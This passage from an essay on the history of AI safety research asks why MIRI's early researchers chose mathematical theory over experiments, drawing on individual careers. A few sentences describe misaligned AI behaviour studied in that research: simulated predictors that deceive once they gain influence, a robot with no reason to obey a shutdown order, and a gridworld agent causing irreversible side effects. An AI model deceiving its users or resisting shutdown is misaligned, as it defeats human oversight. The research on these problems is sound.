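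He read the Sequences in about early 2013. From August to December he studied mathematics outside his job at Google, usually for 30 to 40 hours a week. He started seven textbooks and finished five, and estimated that he studied for slightly less than 500 hours. At MIRI's December workshop he helped Fallenstein discover a new result about agents that trust their successors. He joined MIRI full-time in April 2014. About a year after the workshop, he reported that he had written or co-written twelve papers and compiled MIRI's research agenda.

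Five hundred hours is about three months of full-time work, the same length as the grants MIRI later gave programmers to retrain in machine learning. A good programmer may therefore have needed about as long to learn MIRI's mathematics as to start reproducing machine learning papers. The comparison is rough, since machine learning would have been harder to learn in 2013 than in 2018, and MIRI had nobody to teach it. Still, if Soares could learn a new field in his spare time, his existing skills don't explain why he chose logic. He learned it because MIRI had persuaded him that the problem needed it.

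Soares's own reasons were partly strategic. When asked in 2015 how long formal logic would remain useful to MIRI's researchers, he replied that MIRI used whatever mathematics looked useful, and that programming would become "much more essential" once researchers knew how to solve simplified versions of their problems. When asked how MIRI could do relevant work without feedback from a real system, he compared MIRI's position to Andrey Kolmogorov's when he was laying the modern foundations of probability theory in the 1930s. Soares suggested that Kolmogorov, if asked how he would increase the chance of his work being useful, might have said that he was still working out what "chance" meant.

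The comparison is persuasive only if there is a general theory of advanced agents to discover, as there was for probability. Soares had adopted that assumption with the rest of MIRI's ideas, so his case also supports the framing explanation. Self-selection probably played a part too. He was reading about type theory and category theory for pleasure before he had heard of MIRI's problems, which few programmers do.

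Jessica Taylor's work varied with the people she worked with. In 2015 Owain Evans of FHI, in collaboration with Taylor, received $227,212 to develop algorithms that learn people's preferences from data about their behaviour, even when they act irrationally (MIRI, *July 2015 Newsletter*). For example, a program that treated every purchase as a sign of what someone wanted would be wrong about a smoker who is trying to quit but keeps buying cigarettes. At MIRI, most of Taylor's published work was theory.

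Two more people with relevant experience joined MIRI from Google in April 2017. According to MIRI (2017), Sam Eisenstat had worked at Google on building deep learning models automatically, and Marcello Herreshoff had gained a background in machine learning during five years as a software engineer. Both had also studied mathematics at university, and Herreshoff had twice received an honourable mention in the Putnam competition. Although experiments were much easier to run by then, both chose theory and were mainly interested in logical uncertainty and the foundations of reasoning.

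That spring, Eisenstat and Taylor were working on the same problem as Scott Garrabrant, whose doctorate was in combinatorics (MIRI). The problem arises in Solomonoff induction, which treats every possible program as a hypothesis. Some of those programs might simulate worlds whose intelligent inhabitants could work out that someone was relying on their predictions. The inhabitants could predict accurately until they had gained a lot of influence, then give a false prediction when it mattered most. The three researchers were looking for a prediction method that avoided this danger. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so experience with neural networks would have given Eisenstat and Taylor little direct advantage over Garrabrant.

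These cases count against the strong version of the supply explanation, because people who could have run experiments worked on theory instead. But MIRI had selected them for that work. It later wrote that it used to require an "extremely close fit" between its research taste and that of the people it hired. Machine learning engineers who wanted to train models would probably have been rejected or never applied, so we would expect to find only those willing to work on theory at MIRI.

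Buck Shlegeris came closer than most to trying both kinds of work. After leaving a software company, he studied machine learning and spent a month on trial with Paul Christiano at OpenAI. OpenAI didn't offer him a job, but suggested he learn more machine learning and apply again. He accepted an offer from MIRI instead, partly because he thought his programming experience would be especially useful there. He later said he hadn't been great at the OpenAI work, partly because he didn't much like experimenting with machine learning.

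His skills and tastes both suited MIRI, as the supply explanation predicts. But he went on to run Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for experiments on AI safety, so neither determined his career.

### Machine learning researchers who shared the concern

Jacob Steinhardt was already a doctoral student in machine learning when he advised MIRI in early 2014 to work on formal specifications and verification. Two years later, he and five others wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which suggested experiments for each problem it described. He had the same kind of training both times, but in between, neural networks had become much more capable and companies had begun to employ people to work on safety.

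The strategy explanation predicts this, though the change may be smaller than it looks. MIRI's question in 2014 lent itself to a formal answer, while *Concrete Problems* was about accidents that researchers could study in existing systems.

Victoria Krakovna belonged to both groups. She co-founded the Future of Life Institute, took a doctorate in statistics at Harvard, and then joined DeepMind as a research scientist. In 2017 she co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which presented a set of very simple video games in which a program moves around a grid of squares. The program learned from a visible score, but the researchers also judged it by a hidden one. In one game, a box blocked the way to the goal. The program could reach the goal fastest by pushing the box into a corner, but the box would then be stuck for good and the program would lose points on the hidden score. The researchers tested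 two deep learning programs, and neither performed satisfactorily on the set of games as a whole.

Krakovna did experiments soon after finishing her training, as the supply explanation predicts. But DeepMind, a laboratory built around experiments, had hired her as a researcher, so working there could explain her experiments equally well.

The gridworlds raise a problem for the strategy explanation. The games were small enough that researchers could have built similar ones in 2012 and trained programs to play them on an ordinary computer, using methods from around 1990. They would have learned little about deep learning, which hardly anyone was using for such tasks at the time, and a journal might not have been interested in the results. But the researchers could still have learned something about side effects and badly chosen scores, so the lack of capable AI systems doesn't fully explain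 why so few people in the community tried.

Stuart Russell's career is evidence to the contrary. According to CHAI's *Our People*, he earned a physics degree from Oxford and a doctorate in computer science from Stanford, then spent decades researching subjects that included machine learning. Yet one of the best known early results from his group at Berkeley was a mathematical model called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this model, a person and a robot both try to achieve the person's goals, but only the person knows what those goals are, so the robot has to learn them by watching. In principle, this gives the robot a reason to accept correction.

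Ryan Carey, then at MIRI, replied with a theoretical paper of his own, arguing that a robot might have no reason to obey a shutdown order if its programmers had made a mistake in describing the person's possible goals. Russell's group and MIRI could argue about the same model because both described safety in terms of agents with goals and beliefs. This is evidence for the framing explanation, since Russell's group had far more experience with machine learning than MIRI.

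All these cases are weaker evidence because they date mostly from 2014 to 2017, after the community had acquired its reputation for theory. In 2012, too few machine learning experts worried about advanced AI to show a pattern.

### Theorists who took up experiments

Jan Leike, who joined DeepMind at about the same time as Krakovna and led the gridworlds paper, had a very different background. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, he had done his doctorate under Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, and had won a best student paper award for a theorem about Thompson sampling.

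Thompson sampling is a way for an agent to act while still learning about its environment. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by the probability it currently assigns to each, and acts for a while as if it were true. If it assigns a 30% chance to the left-hand slot machine paying better than the right, it plays the left one about 30% of the time, so it keeps gathering evidence about both. Leike and his co-authors proved that this works as well as possible in the long run across a very wide range of environments.

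Leike also worked with Taylor and Fallenstein on "the grain of truth problem", in a paper listed in MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016). By Bayes' theorem, a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · 0 / P(E) = 0

An agent can learn how another agent behaves only if it already considers that behaviour possible. This is hard to arrange when two agents reason about each other, because each must have hypotheses that include an agent as sophisticated as itself. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein constructed a set of possible behaviours large enough to include those of the agents who reason about it. One of the three was a specialist in AIXI, one a graduate in machine learning and one a mathematician, and any of them might have been expected to find the paper interesting.

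FHI then hired Leike as its machine learning research fellow. He worked with OpenAI and DeepMind on what a learning system might do when its reward signal becomes sparse or disappears because nobody is supervising it. He also studied how different learning algorithms react when their reward function changes. By February 2017 he was at DeepMind.

Few people knew the theory of idealized agents better than Leike, yet he moved to experiments soon after his doctorate. The framing explanation doesn't easily account for this unless he had stopped thinking of AI as an idealized agent, and nothing suggests he suddenly changed his mind. The strategy explanation fits better, because by then he could run worthwhile experiments at OpenAI and DeepMind. The move was also easier for him than it would have been for a specialist in provability logic, because his theoretical work was about reinforcement learning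 and he already knew the concepts behind the software.

Paul Christiano's early work with MIRI was on probability and truth in formal languages, and he gave a talk about it at Harvard in October 2013 (MIRI). By early 2017 he was at OpenAI, where he was lead author of the paper that introduced the human-feedback method behind RL-Teacher. Leike was one of his co-authors.

Christiano's olympiad medal and his work in logic evidently didn't prevent him from leading experimental research. He remained close enough to MIRI for the institute to hold a workshop on his research agenda in 2017, but he and its researchers disagreed about what to work on. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, whose own research is largely theoretical, and then became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He moved from theory to experiments and back, so he was probably choosing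 methods to suit the problem. But he was unusually able, and most of the 2013 workshop participants may not have been capable of the same.

Many of MIRI's other mathematicians stayed with theory. In 2017 Garrabrant reorganised agent foundations into four problems. He and Demski later presented these as parts of one problem, "embedded agency", which concerns how an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent. Fallenstein and Benson-Tilsen also continued to work on theory at MIRI.

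Employers make it harder to judge the effect of training by counting who moved to experimental work and who stayed in theory. Leike and Christiano ran experiments at companies that specialised in that work, while Garrabrant and Demski proved theorems at MIRI, which specialised in theory. People also choose their employers. A mathematician who had become interested in neural networks had good reasons to leave MIRI, and one who loved logic had few other places to go.

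MIRI's change of direction avoids part of this difficulty, because its leaders stayed at MIRI. In 2017 MIRI started new projects that relied much more on programming and experiments, alongside its work on agent foundations. It found these projects easier to hire for, because the work gave researchers more guidance about what to do next. Yudkowsky and Soares's formal education hadn't changed, so it can't explain the new direction. They had revised their views about how soon advanced AI might arrive and what it would look like, which favours the strategy and framing explanations.

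MIRI changed course again in 2024, towards public policy and outreach. A reader of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024) welcomed the decision but asked whether staff recruited largely for their technical knowledge, rationality and optimism about solving alignment would be able to follow. The question applies the supply explanation to a choice between research and politics. MIRI chose the new direction despite this possible mismatch, just as it had chosen to focus on mathematics in 2013 before hiring the mathematicians.

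### The people entering the field now

AI safety has grown a lot since MIRI's workshops, and much of its research now involves experiments on language models. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. The programme's admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

These figures show how many people want to enter the field, but not what they studied. They suggest that the supply of recruits limits research much less than it used to. When a programme turns away nearly everyone who applies, its choice of applicants and mentors largely determines what kind of research its trainees do. A mathematician who gets in will probably work on whatever the mentor works on.

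Alignment researchers now often publish on the rationalist forum LessWrong, and many prominent ones credit Yudkowsky's writings with drawing them into the field. If many of these readers now run experiments, the writing can't have been enough by itself to turn people into theorists in 2012. However, prominent researchers may have read it many years ago, and we don't know how many of the new applicants have read it. Many students now come to safety research through university computer science departments, and they can learn about AI risk from newspapers.

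Money and mentors have much more influence than they did in 2012. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers. Dan Hendrycks called the recent enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blamed the opinions of leaders at the AI company Anthropic and of associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models at universities, joked in 2024 that students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free pizza.

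If they are right, many new researchers study interpretability because mentors and grants are available for it. In 2013, MIRI's open problems and paid workshops similarly drew people towards logic. The research is now mostly experimental, but leaders and funders still help decide what newcomers learn.

AI safety research has moved from theory towards experiments without adopting all the habits of academic machine learning. David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, and wrote in 2023 that one common answer was "We don't know how to write ML papers." According to Transformer, natural language processing researchers are frustrated that newcomers to interpretability tend to reinvent existing methods because they don't engage meaningfully with mainstream academic venues. These accounts suggest that some people now run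 experiments without much of the training that comes with a research degree. With better tools, a beginner needs far less help to do this than in 2012.

Some people with mathematical training still do theory, but often on different subjects from MIRI's theorists. Jesse Hoogland studied physics and was already interested in the mathematics of learning systems when he joined MATS, which he calls the turning point in his move to full-time safety work. He now leads a group that uses the mathematics of statistical learning to study how neural networks develop. Jacob Hilton, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, runs the Alignment Research Center. Their training and experience may explain why they chose theory, but both apply it to trained networks, and neither gives special attention to idealized agents. Mathematical training is therefore a poor explanation for MIRI's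 focus on them.

Agent foundations research continues on a smaller scale and remains closely tied to the original community. Alex Altair, who was at MIRI in 2013 and wrote a paper on Newcomb's problem there, recently recruited people for Dovetail, his own agent foundations group. He told Transformer that choosing someone he already knew was much easier than vetting "literally a random person from the internet".
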